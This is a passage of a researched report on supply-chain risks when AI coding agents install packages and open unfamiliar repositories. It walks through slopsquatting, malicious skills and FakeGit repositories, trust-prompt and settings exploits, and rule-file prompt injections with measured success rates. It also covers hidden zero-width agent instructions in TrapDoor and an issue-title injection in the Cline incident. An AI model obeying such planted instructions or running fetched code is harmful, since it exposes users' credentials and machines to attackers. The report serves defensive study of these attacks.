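Small differences in method can change these rates considerably. Python programmers install the package opencv-python but write "import cv2" in their code, so a researcher who treats every imported name as a package name will find errors in correct programs. Earlier versions of Churilov's study did this, and also relied on an outdated list of existing packages. Correcting these two problems and some smaller ones lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

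All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of four AI companies, though the registries block some of the names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of an existing package, so a malicious package with one of those names would also reach people who mistype the real one. Churilov estimates that searching for invented names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new package before it goes public.

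Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register invented names. Churilov checked again after about six months and found that 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, had been registered. One of the 25 carried malware, and npm had already removed it. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. His list of shared names had accidentally been public for most of that time. The names on it were registered no more often than the others, although the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

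At least 23 of the invented names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later took down. The models may have learned these names from old code or documentation that still mentions them.

As of July 2026, there was apparently no public report of a slopsquatting attack with an actual victim. Malicious packages with known victims have so far mostly been distributed in other ways, such as through stolen accounts. The low rate of registration is somewhat reassuring, but it could rise quickly because the method is cheap and needs little skill.

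### What an existence check misses

The obvious defence against invented package names is to look each name up in the registry before installing it. A coding agent often makes this check simply by trying to install the package, because a failed installation returns an error that it can read. It may then search for the right package, so most invented names probably never reach the final diff. Any invented name that does install is one that someone has registered.

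| Name in the install command | Registry's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name that nobody has registered | Error | Nothing installs |
| An invented name that an attacker has registered | Package found | The attacker's code installs |
| A bait package such as @solana-launchpad/sdk | Package found | The bait installs and brings its payload |
| cv2, the import name of opencv-python | Error | Nothing installs until the agent finds the right name |

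Spracklen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a package's presence in a public registry is no evidence that it is safe. Checking that a package exists can catch an invented name, but not after an attacker has registered it.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to estimate how many bad names an existence check would let through. They gave 300 Python tasks to a small model running on the user's own hardware (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and passed the tasks it failed to a larger model from the same family. A filter looked up every package name in PyPI and, if the package existed, judged details such as the number of maintainers and whether it linked to GitHub. The filter flagged 179 names, counting repeats, and half of them were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would have caught only the other half.

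That probably overstates the problem. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 concern six names, including pil, faiss and skimage. Programmers correctly use these names to import well-known packages that they install under other names. For instance, "import PIL" is the right way to use the image library Pillow. Another flagged name, taskgraph, belongs at least partly to a Mozilla project. Such names can still be dangerous if an agent sees that "PIL" is missing and installs whatever package has that name. But a flag on one of them doesn't show that the model invented anything or that an attacker owns the package.

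The filter also relies on evidence that attackers can fake. The number of maintainers and the GitHub link supplied 82% of the information it used, and an attacker can add a link in a minute. Raj and Sahu found that the small model rarely failed on routine tasks such as data processing. It did worst on prompts designed to make it invent packages, failing up to 73% of the time even after a second attempt.

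Giving a model better information reduces invented package names, but the available tests don't cover full agents. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares several remedies across eight models, some of them very small. One remedy was retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Averaged over the models, retrieval reduced the share of invented names in Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them, to prevent invented names altogether. But if such a system uses the registry as its list of valid names, an attacker can add a name to the list by registering it.

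Churilov excluded agents that can look things up from his study and noted that retrieval could eliminate invented names. His rates describe what models write from memory, not how often agents install bad packages. The installation rate could be much lower, because trying to install most unregistered names produces an error, but it also depends on how many of those names attackers register.

Agents make a similar mistake with repository addresses. People often remember a project's name but not the account that owns it, so they may ask an agent to clone (download a full copy of) "the calendar project" and leave it to work out the address. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. Some of the wrong addresses were free for anyone to register, and widely used coding assistants ran download commands containing such errors.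 The 92% figure is for models tested outside a coding product, and recent projects are a hard test because many appeared after the models were trained. An agent that searched first would often find the right address. But a team that avoids the package registry by having the agent copy source files can still end up with a stranger's code.

### Invented names in instruction files

The studies above look at what a model writes during one task. An invented package name can last much longer if a model writes it into instructions that other agents follow. Many coding agents can load skills, which are text files that explain how to do a particular kind of task and often contain commands to run. People share skills through public repositories, as they do code.

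In December 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, began searching GitHub for commands that mention unregistered npm packages. One name, react-codeshift, appeared in over 200 repositories. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 skills written by a language model to a public collection. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift to modernise old code. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Both make automatic changes to source code, so the combined name sounded reasonable.

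The skills used npx, a command that fetches a package from npm and runs it in one step. If the package isn't already on the machine, npx prompts for permission to install it, and Eriksen expects most people and agents to agree. An attacker who registered the name could then have run code on the machines of anyone who followed the skill.

The name had spread to 237 repositories by the time he registered it himself on 14 January 2026. Most were direct copies of the original collection. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 projects, and someone else had translated it into Japanese without noticing that the tool did not exist. None of the repositories was a major project.

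Eriksen published an empty package, which got about 74 downloads on the first day. That is normal because automated scanners and mirror sites fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but this one still got one to four a day over the next five days. Eriksen thinks these came from agents following the skill. That's plausible, though they could also have come from people who pasted the same command. Nobody was harmed, and the numbers are tiny compared with Lanyado's 30,000.

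The case still shows a weakness in using hallucination rates to measure risk. A model made the mistake once, and people and tools copied it hundreds of times. A better model would not correct those copies, and an agent that reads one is following written instructions, as its user would normally want, rather than inventing a package.

Human authors make the same mistake. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, and getting an error because the package named in the command did not exist. If an attacker had registered the name first, Eriksen would have seen only a normal request to install the package, and he admits that he would have agreed.

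An attacker can also use a skill to steer an agent. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary skills so that a model working on a harmless task would tend to choose a package of the attacker's choice, without changing the model or the user's request. The altered skills worked on several models and kinds of task, and the scanners tested had difficulty detecting them. The tests used fairly small open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and measured which packages appeared in the generated code, not whether anyone installed them. Stronger models may be harder to steer, but a skill reaches the agent more reliably than a persuasive README, because the user has already installed it as guidance to follow and the agent need not find it in a search. Anyone who reviews a skill as harmless documentation may therefore be approving many later package choices at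 once.

### FakeGit and the search for new tools

Agents also look for skills and tools themselves, and attackers have put malicious ones where agents will find them. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, which the company collectively calls FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI system to an outside service such as email or a database. The number of new AI-themed repositories peaked in April 2026.

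The attackers mostly used old methods of deception. They copied real projects, imitated the profiles of known developers and wrote convincing READMEs. One account name differed from a real developer's by a single character. A fake version of a popular skill collection had 63 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, which people often take as a sign of quality), while the original had more than 67,000. The fake version's README contained instructions to download and run a file, which installed software that steals passwords and active login sessions. Public directories of AI tools listed the malicious repositories more than 600 times, and some reproduced the attackers' instructions in full.

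Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but not all of them led to infections, as Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* points out. Island sells a secure browser to businesses, and its advice to companies on controlling how agents obtain tools fits that product well.

The company also tested what AI systems would do with these repositories. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing "cinematic" prompts and to give installation instructions. The agent searched the web and opened two repositories, one legitimate and one malicious. It recommended the legitimate one but offered the other as an alternative, repeating the malicious repository's instructions to download a program and click past any Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude inspected the malicious repository more closely, recognised its contents as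 suspicious and declined to recommend it. Gemini and ChatGPT, asked for a free tool to connect to Walmart, both recommended a malicious repository as the best place to start.

Island doesn't say how many runs it made, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. In the examples it describes, the AI system gave its user a link or instructions, and a person still had to run the file. The results do show that attackers don't need to write specifically for agents. FakeGit had targeted human developers for years, and the same copied profiles and polished READMEs worked on AI systems too. That makes it harder to infer from PromptMink's documentation that its authors wrote it for agents.

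The runs in which Claude declined suggest that a closer look can be enough when the evidence is in the repository. One of the FakeGit downloads, supposedly a connector for the Databricks data service, held only a short launch command, a renamed program for running scripts and a text file of disguised code. An agent that opened it would have had good reason to stop. An agent that read @solana-launchpad/sdk just as carefully would have found working code and a list of dependencies, and would have had to open those packages as well to find the evidence.

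## How can an unfamiliar repository do harm before there is a diff to review?

An agent usually has to download a repository before it can inspect it closely, and opening the download can be enough to start an attack. Suppose the booking team asks its agent whether the calendar project would suit the repeating-bookings feature. Even if the agent decides it wouldn't and proposes no change, it has probably already read the project's documentation, installed its dependencies and run its tests on a machine that may hold the team's passwords and keys.

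### From clone to diff

The order varies somewhat between tools and tasks, but most evaluations go through these steps.

| Step | What happens | What outside text or code can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Git copies the repository onto the machine | Normally nothing, because copying a file doesn't run it |
| Open | The agent starts in the new folder and asks whether the user trusts it | Nothing, if the prompt works as intended |
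| Load settings | The agent applies settings stored in the repository | Start programs before the user has typed a request |
| Read documentation | The language model reads the README, instruction files and source code | Influence which commands the agent runs next |
| Install | The agent installs the project's dependencies | Run install scripts from any of the packages |
| Run | The agent runs the project's tests or setup commands | Run any code in the project, and fetch more |
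| Propose a diff | The agent presents its changes | Enter the host project, if a reviewer accepts them |

Rejecting the diff does not undo the earlier steps. The agent's final message may not mention anything unusual either, because the agent sees only the printed output of the programs it runs.

A more cautious language model would help with only some of these steps. It might refuse a suspicious instruction in a README, but it cannot block the settings, because the program around the model loads them before the model receives any input.

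### Settings that start programs

Teams keep agent settings in the repository so that everyone works with the same ones. Some of these settings start programs, so an attacker who owns the repository can choose which programs run. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically, for instance at the start of a session or after each edit. A project can also list MCP servers, and a local one is a program that the agent starts on the user's machine.

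For this reason, agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they load its settings. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 3 August 2026) examines what can run in Codex and Claude Code between the user's "yes" and the first request. Codex asks the user to approve each hook separately and stores a fingerprint of the approved definition, so a changed definition needs a new approval. But if the definition refers to a script, the fingerprint does not cover the script's contents.

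The researchers then found two ways to get the same result without a hook. In Codex, they used the project's settings to specify a local MCP server, which Codex started as soon as they opened the trusted project. In Claude Code, they used the settings to change where the program looks for ordinary tools. When Claude Code tried to run Git at startup to learn about the project, it ran a program from the repository instead. That program could pass the request on to the real Git, so the session continued normally. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval for a command.

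In a related change, Anthropic's release notes say that Claude Code on Windows now skips folders of this kind when it looks for programs such as Git. The entry mentions only Windows, whereas Datadog's example used folders found on a Mac.

Attackers already use such settings. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and the editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task that the project defined. It also cites three malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code. The hooks ran each time someone reopened an affected project, so one installation could have effects for weeks. Datadog sells a product that monitors coding agents, but its article describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

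Some versions of these agents ran a project's code before the user had answered the trust prompt. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how this happened in Claude Code through hooks and through a setting that names a script for fetching the user's access key. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists related flaws in Cursor, Codex and the editor Zed. Such flaws are plainly bugs, since the prompt is pointless if the code has already run.

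Agent settings can be risky without being malicious. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned the agent configurations of 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September. Of these, 511 were collections of skills and 2,660 were setups that combined at least two kinds of agent file. They found a security exposure in 15.4% of the setups. The most common was an MCP server listed without a version number, which appeared in 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of those that configured MCP servers. Without a fixed version, the same settings file can later start different code, so an attacker who takes over the server publisher's account could reach users without changing the repository they opened. Other setups gave the agent advance permission to run very broad classes of command.

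These figures describe only what the files contain, because Kapner and colleagues did not test what happens when someone opens the projects. They found many of the repositories through lists and topics devoted to agents, so the sample isn't typical of GitHub. They also had to withdraw 62 findings because their scanner had treated permission to use a common search tool as permission to run anything. The tool can launch other programs, but Claude Code's advance approval doesn't cover that use. Whether a settings file is dangerous can therefore depend on which agent reads it.

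### What the trust prompt tells the user

Recent versions of Claude Code show a prompt that reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Adversa AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, shows that accepting this prompt can start an MCP server with all of the user's access. The company built a repository with two small settings files, one that described the server and one that approved it in advance. The server started after the user pressed Enter once. The main test used Claude Code 2.1.129, and the same approach worked in the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

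Of the four prompts, Gemini's and Cursor's warn about the project's MCP servers, but only Gemini's lists them by name. The other two don't mention the servers. All four preselect the option to trust the folder.

Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position is that a user who trusts the folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Code that runs before the user decides whether to trust the folder counts as a vulnerability, as in a flaw that Anthropic fixed in October 2025, but code that runs after the user agrees does not. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to.

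Anthropic's position has some merit. A programmer who downloads a project and runs its tests gives it the same access, and no prompt can establish whether a stranger is honest. The wording mentions executing files, but it omits that a program may start immediately, before any request, and doesn't identify the program. The word "here" also suggests a limit that doesn't exist, since the server could read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the machine. A user could reasonably think the question is whether Claude may work on these files, and agree without meaning to run anything.

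The trust prompt is especially awkward for someone evaluating a repository. The booking team opens the calendar project to find out whether it deserves trust, but they have to answer that question before the agent can inspect it. An honest answer would be "not yet", but then the agent can't do the job. Datadog's advice is more practical here. It recommends treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine that holds no credentials.

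A more informative prompt is possible, and Claude Code had one before version 2.1. It warned that the project's server file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with the servers switched off. Claude Code still shows a separate red warning, with refusal preselected, when a project tries to switch off permission requests. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings concern different parts of the system and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. That explains the red warning, but not why users should get less information about a program that can start without any action by the model. Even Gemini's list has limits, because an attacker can give a malicious server an ordinary name such as "linter", the usual word for a tool that checks coding style.

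Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, which does not appear in some kinds of session. In Adversa AI's test, the repository's own settings had given that approval in advance. Claude Code changes often, so a team would need to check whether its version still allows this.

In automated jobs, nobody sees a prompt. Many projects run an agent on a server whenever someone opens a pull request, for instance to review it. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official tool for doing this on GitHub started the MCP servers defined in the proposed change. A diff exists by then, but its code can run before anyone reads it. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own repository with a planted secret. On a real project, the damage would depend on which credentials the job could reach.

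### Instructions in text the agent reads

Many repositories contain instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, that set out the project's conventions for coding agents. An attacker can insert a malicious instruction among the genuine ones. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding assistants followed such instructions.

The researchers took five rule files from a popular public collection, matched each with an open-source project, and added one of 314 malicious instructions. The instructions described tasks from a library of security tests, such as gathering files or creating a user account, in neutral language that avoided words like "steal". In a standard introduction, the researchers claimed that the task was a compulsory first step, needed for debugging. They then asked the assistant to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded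 the commands it ran. These are the success rates for the TypeScript project.

| Assistant | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Cursor's automatic setting reached 84.1% on one of the other projects and 66.9% on the project with the lowest rate. The same two models resisted more often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the product a model runs in seems to matter as well as the model.

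The researchers had set both assistants to run commands without asking, which many developers do to save time. The rates therefore apply when nobody checks the commands. Each test ran only once. The scoring software counted a partial match as a success, but two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand, agreed with the software in 99.1% of cases, and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole task.

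The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the wording of the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, each of five different requests led to at least 15 successes. But when the researchers weakened the introduction that presented the task as necessary, one version succeeded only once and another never did. The assistants evidently had some ability to ignore a bare instruction from a stranger.

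Asking the user to approve each command would have stopped some of these attacks, but Liu and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it. First, an assistant can write the harmful step into the project's source code, where it runs the next time the developer starts the program. Second, text that the assistant reads can change the assistant's settings. Their later article describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let instructions hidden in source files make the assistant turn on automatic approval.

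All of these tests used products and models from mid-2025, and command approval has changed since then. According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal now start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The user sees fewer approval requests. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends virtual machines for work with untrusted content and acknowledges that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

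There is less evidence about newer agents, but it suggests the problem remains. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept in which a library's documentation led Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to run a malicious program during a security review. Both agents were using a second model to approve commands. The institute gives no success rate, so its result can't be compared with the 84% from 2025. The brief also mentions that when the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction telling agents to delete code, Claude Code noticed it and stopped, but some other agents did not. Current agents may well be better at spotting crude instructions but still vulnerable to ones that fit the task.

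### The Mozilla 0DIN demonstration

An attack can succeed even when the documentation contains only normal setup instructions. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, their June work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. They gave Claude Code a freshly downloaded repository and asked it to get the project running.

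1. The setup notes told new users to install the requirements and then run an initialisation command once.
2. Claude Code installed the requirements and tried to use the program, which refused to work. The error message named the initialisation command.
3. Claude Code ran that command, as it would to fix any routine error.
4. The command started a setup script, which looked up a text entry in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The researchers controlled the entry, and the script executed whatever text it received.
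5. The text opened a connection to the researchers' server, through which they could type commands on the machine as if they were its user.

The developer saw only two lines about a successful setup. The harmful code was never in the repository, so neither scanning nor reading the files could have revealed it. The attacker could replace it at any time by editing the DNS entry, which would create no commit and therefore no diff.

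The repository's setup script contains a line that executes text from an outside source. A careful reader would have good reason to stop there, even without knowing what the text was, so Hall and Engelbrecht probably go too far in claiming that every file in the repository would pass review. But the agent had no obvious reason to open the script. The setup notes contained nothing meant to override the user's request, so a filter for suspicious wording would have had little to find.

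The attack was a proof of concept, as Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also notes, and the researchers don't report any victims, name the model or give the number of attempts. A programmer who followed the same instructions by hand would have fallen for it too. An agent makes this more likely mainly because it moves from the error to the suggested fix without a pause when someone might look at the script.

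0DIN recommends that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything they fetch. This would help with the scripts, but a server can return harmless text for the preview and something else when the command runs. To prevent this, the agent would have to save the fetched text it showed the user and run that exact copy.

### TrapDoor

Getting a project to run usually means installing its dependencies and running any install scripts they carry. In the TrapDoor campaign of May 2026, attackers used such scripts along with several other methods.

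Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* counts 34 malicious packages: 21 on npm, 7 on PyPI and 6 on Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. The earliest dates from 19 May. They targeted people who work on cryptocurrency and AI, and searched for login keys, cloud credentials and digital wallets. Notebookcheck reports that the npm packages attacked during installation, the PyPI packages when a program first loaded them, and the Rust packages when a programmer built the project. Blocking install scripts would have stopped only the npm packages. The PyPI packages also fetched their harmful code from a website, much as 0DIN's demonstration fetched its code through DNS, so the attacker could change that code without publishing a new version.

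TrapDoor also planted instruction files for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code in repositories, with part of the text in invisible, zero-width characters. A person could easily miss these instructions, but an agent would read a request for what looked like a routine security scan. The scan sent secrets from the machine to the attacker. According to Phoenix Security, the attacker also opened pull requests to real AI projects, including LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models.

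It isn't clear how much damage any of this did. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, refers to significant harm, but the summary is marked as AI-generated. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that public reports don't establish a definitive list of victims or the size of any losses. The packages could steal credentials without an agent's help, so even a confirmed theft wouldn't show that the instruction files had worked. According to Notebookcheck, the security company Socket detected the packages in a median time of about five and a half minutes. An agent can still install a package within seconds of its release, and detection by one company doesn't remove the package from the registry.

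### The Cline incident

The February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with text that a stranger could submit to a project and ended with an install script on other people's machines. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the project's own account of the attack.

On 21 December 2025, the Cline team set up an automated job in which Claude sorted reports from users on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it. An attacker could put instructions in a report's title and have Claude execute them on the server running the job. The job had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache with altered files to get code into the publishing job and reach the secret tokens it used.

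A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report until he made it public on 9 February. The team then removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Rizwan says an attacker could use the route through the cache, and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but doesn't reconstruct how the token was stolen.

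The unauthorised release differed from the previous one only in its version number and a new install script. The script installed OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a self-hosted autonomous AI agent. Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that no malicious code reached users. That is fair, but people who updated one agent received a second one they hadn't asked for, and the same script could have installed any other software. The release stayed available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

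Cline has since removed the automated sorting. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and attaches a record linking each version to its source commit. Its audit found no unauthorised change to the source repository, so reading the project's commits in February would not have revealed the attack. A reviewer could have spotted the risk only in a change the team itself made in December, which let an agent that could run commands read text from strangers.

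## Which hidden dependencies and flaws come in with imported code?

Most packages that agents add are not malicious, but they can bring in dozens of other packages that nobody on the team chose, any of which may contain a security flaw. Copying source files into the project avoids some of these extra packages, but the team then has to learn about and fix flaws with little help from its tools.

### How one line becomes dozens of packages

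A single line for a calendar package in the booking team's manifest can bring in a long chain of transitive dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) gives an example from Maven, a package system for Java. The project's manifest lists eight packages, but the project ends up with 127. One of the eight, a web framework, brings in 47 others.

Arafat also worked out the full dependency trees of 50 popular projects in each of ten package systems. The average project had 83.7 packages on npm, 80.3 on Maven and 10.2 on PyPI. Individual projects varied greatly, and the npm figure includes packages that only developers need, such as test tools. The npm projects listed about 31 of their packages in the manifest and the Maven projects only about five, so a reader of a Java manifest sees a much smaller share of the project's dependencies.

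Large dependency trees are not new. According to *Small World with High Risks* (2019), the average npm package in 2018 depended on 2.8 others directly and about 80 indirectly. A typical package had fewer, because a minority with very large trees raised the average. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that half of the npm packages with dependencies had at least 21 transitive ones.

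Agents' lists of dependencies are similarly incomplete. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports that when an agent listed three dependencies for a Python project, running the project typically loaded 37 packages. The paper also gives a much lower ratio for Python, 2.5 packages for each one listed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A program may hardly use many of these packages. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) cites earlier research that found this to be true of most transitive dependencies on Maven. A flaw in a function that never runs may do no harm, but a harmful install script can run even if the program never uses the package.

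### What is the chance that one package is compromised?

Suppose a project has 80 packages, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. The 0.1% is an invented figure for illustration. Each package is then clean with probability 0.999, and all 80 are clean with probability 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92.3%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

With ten packages, roughly the PyPI average, the same calculation gives 1.0%.

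The packages are not fully independent, because one person often publishes several. The Shai-Hulud worm used each stolen account to infect that maintainer's other packages. Voss also lists chalk and debug, two npm packages that attackers took over in September 2025. Suppose 20 people publish the 80 packages, four each, and stealing an account compromises all four. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one compromised package falls to 2.0%, but each stolen account would give the project four malicious packages at once. If a single account published all 80, the chance would be 0.1%.

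Shared accounts therefore make 7.7% too high for a single project, given the same 0.1% per package. No pattern of connections could raise the figure above 8%, the sum of the 80 individual chances. But connections also expose many projects to the same problem at once. When the author of left-pad, a tiny npm package, removed it from the registry, more than 5,000 packages that indirectly depended on it stopped working. Some of their maintainers hadn't known they used it. Malicious code in such a package could have reached the same projects.

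It is also unrealistic to assume that every package is equally likely to be malicious. Attackers prefer widely used packages and maintainer accounts that are easy to steal, and PromptMink's bait packages deliberately included a malicious dependency. Eighty packages from one careful organisation may well be safer than ten from unknown publishers.

### How often do agents choose versions with known flaws?

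Published security flaws are much more common than malicious packages. Black Duck, which sells tools for finding such flaws, found an average of 581 per audited codebase in its 2026 report, up from 280 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*. A few applications with tens of thousands of flaws raise that average considerably.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose a known-vulnerable version when they add or update a package, meaning a version with a flaw that was already public at the time. The study examined pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories and found 117,062 dependency changes in the manifests.

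| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |
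| Net effect (fixes minus introductions) | −98 | +1,316 |

When agents chose an unsafe version of a package, a safe one already existed in most cases. The agents' mistakes were also harder to correct, because the fix could require a new major version, which usually has changes that can break the code using the package. However, 23.3% of the flaws that humans introduced were critical, compared with 12.0% of those that agents introduced.

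These figures don't show that replacing a human with an agent causes more flaws. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had worked on similar tasks, and they describe the human pull requests only as a baseline. Humans made an average of 9.6 dependency changes per pull request, while agents made 1.6. Some of the human pull requests were probably large upgrades, and a person who sets out to replace vulnerable packages will fix many flaws. This especially affects the net effect, because an agent that nobody asks to update packages has little opportunity to improve its total. The gap between 2.46% and 1.64% is less affected, but it could also reflect different programming languages, projects or instructions.

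The data are also old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and nearly two thirds came from OpenAI's Codex. A fair test would give agents and programmers the same tasks in the same repositories. Singla and colleagues propose an agent benchmark that holds the repository, the task and the date of the security data constant, but they have not yet built it.

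### Why do two studies of the same data disagree?

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and concluded that agents rarely add dependencies. Only 345 of the 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) did so. The agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies.

Much of the contrast comes from what each study counted. Singla and colleagues counted every changed dependency. Humans made more than half of those changes, and 55% of the agents' changes were removals or updates. Twist and Zhang counted pull requests that added at least one new dependency. A pull request that starts a new project with twenty packages would therefore count as twenty changes for Singla and colleagues but as one pull request for Twist and Zhang. The studies also differed in coverage, as Twist and Zhang looked at four languages and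 Singla and colleagues at seven package systems.

But these differences don't explain the whole gap. Singla and colleagues' data included about 24,000 additions, 45% of the agents' changes. Twist and Zhang found 2,128, although they had about 80% of the same pull requests. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the software recognised new dependencies. Twist and Zhang's results by language suggest one possible cause.

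| Language | Pull requests | Those adding a dependency | New dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 | 95 |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 | 1,237 |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 | 203 |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 | 593 |

Twist and Zhang counted only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests as adding a package, which seems implausibly few. In those languages, the manifest groups packages under a heading such as "dependencies", and a diff often shows a new line without its heading. A program that needs the heading to recognise a dependency would miss most small additions but would catch packages listed in a new manifest created by an agent. That would explain why the nine pull requests contain more than ten new packages each. Go manifests often use a similar grouping. In Python and C#, a dependency line can usually be recognised by itself, and the study found many more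 pull requests that added packages. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, but they acknowledge that their patterns may miss cases in partial diffs.

Singla and colleagues, by contrast, may have overcounted. If an agent adds the same package to several manifests in a repository, a simple count would record one decision several times. Neither study gives a reliable rate at which agents add dependencies. The 1.3% is probably too low, and 117,062 is a count of changes by both groups that is of little use for judging any one pull request.

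Twist and Zhang regard the 75% as good practice, and specifying a version does make an installation easier to repeat. But if the agent picks a bad version, specifying it also keeps that version in place.

### Why do agents choose old versions?

Language models tend to choose old package versions when they write them from memory. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and asked for a version number beside each imported package. For each model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the training data ended. The researchers think this is because older releases have had more time to appear in the tutorials and manifests that models learn from.

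The models also tended to pick the same versions. For the web package `requests`, 75% of the answers specified version 2.31.0, although more than 50 releases exist. A flaw in such a version can spread to thousands of unrelated projects.

In 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one package had a known flaw. When a model gave no version for a package, the researchers assumed the newest release. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages, so its figure of 46% mostly reflects the versions it chose. Many of the flaws were public before the models' training ended, so the training data could have included information about them. Instructing the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable version limits from an external source substantially reduced the number of flaws.

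Some old package versions fail to install or are incompatible with the generated code, and an agent that runs its code will notice. A version that works but has a security flaw produces no error. Wang and colleagues give the example of cryptography 41.0.3, which installs normally but has seven known flaws.

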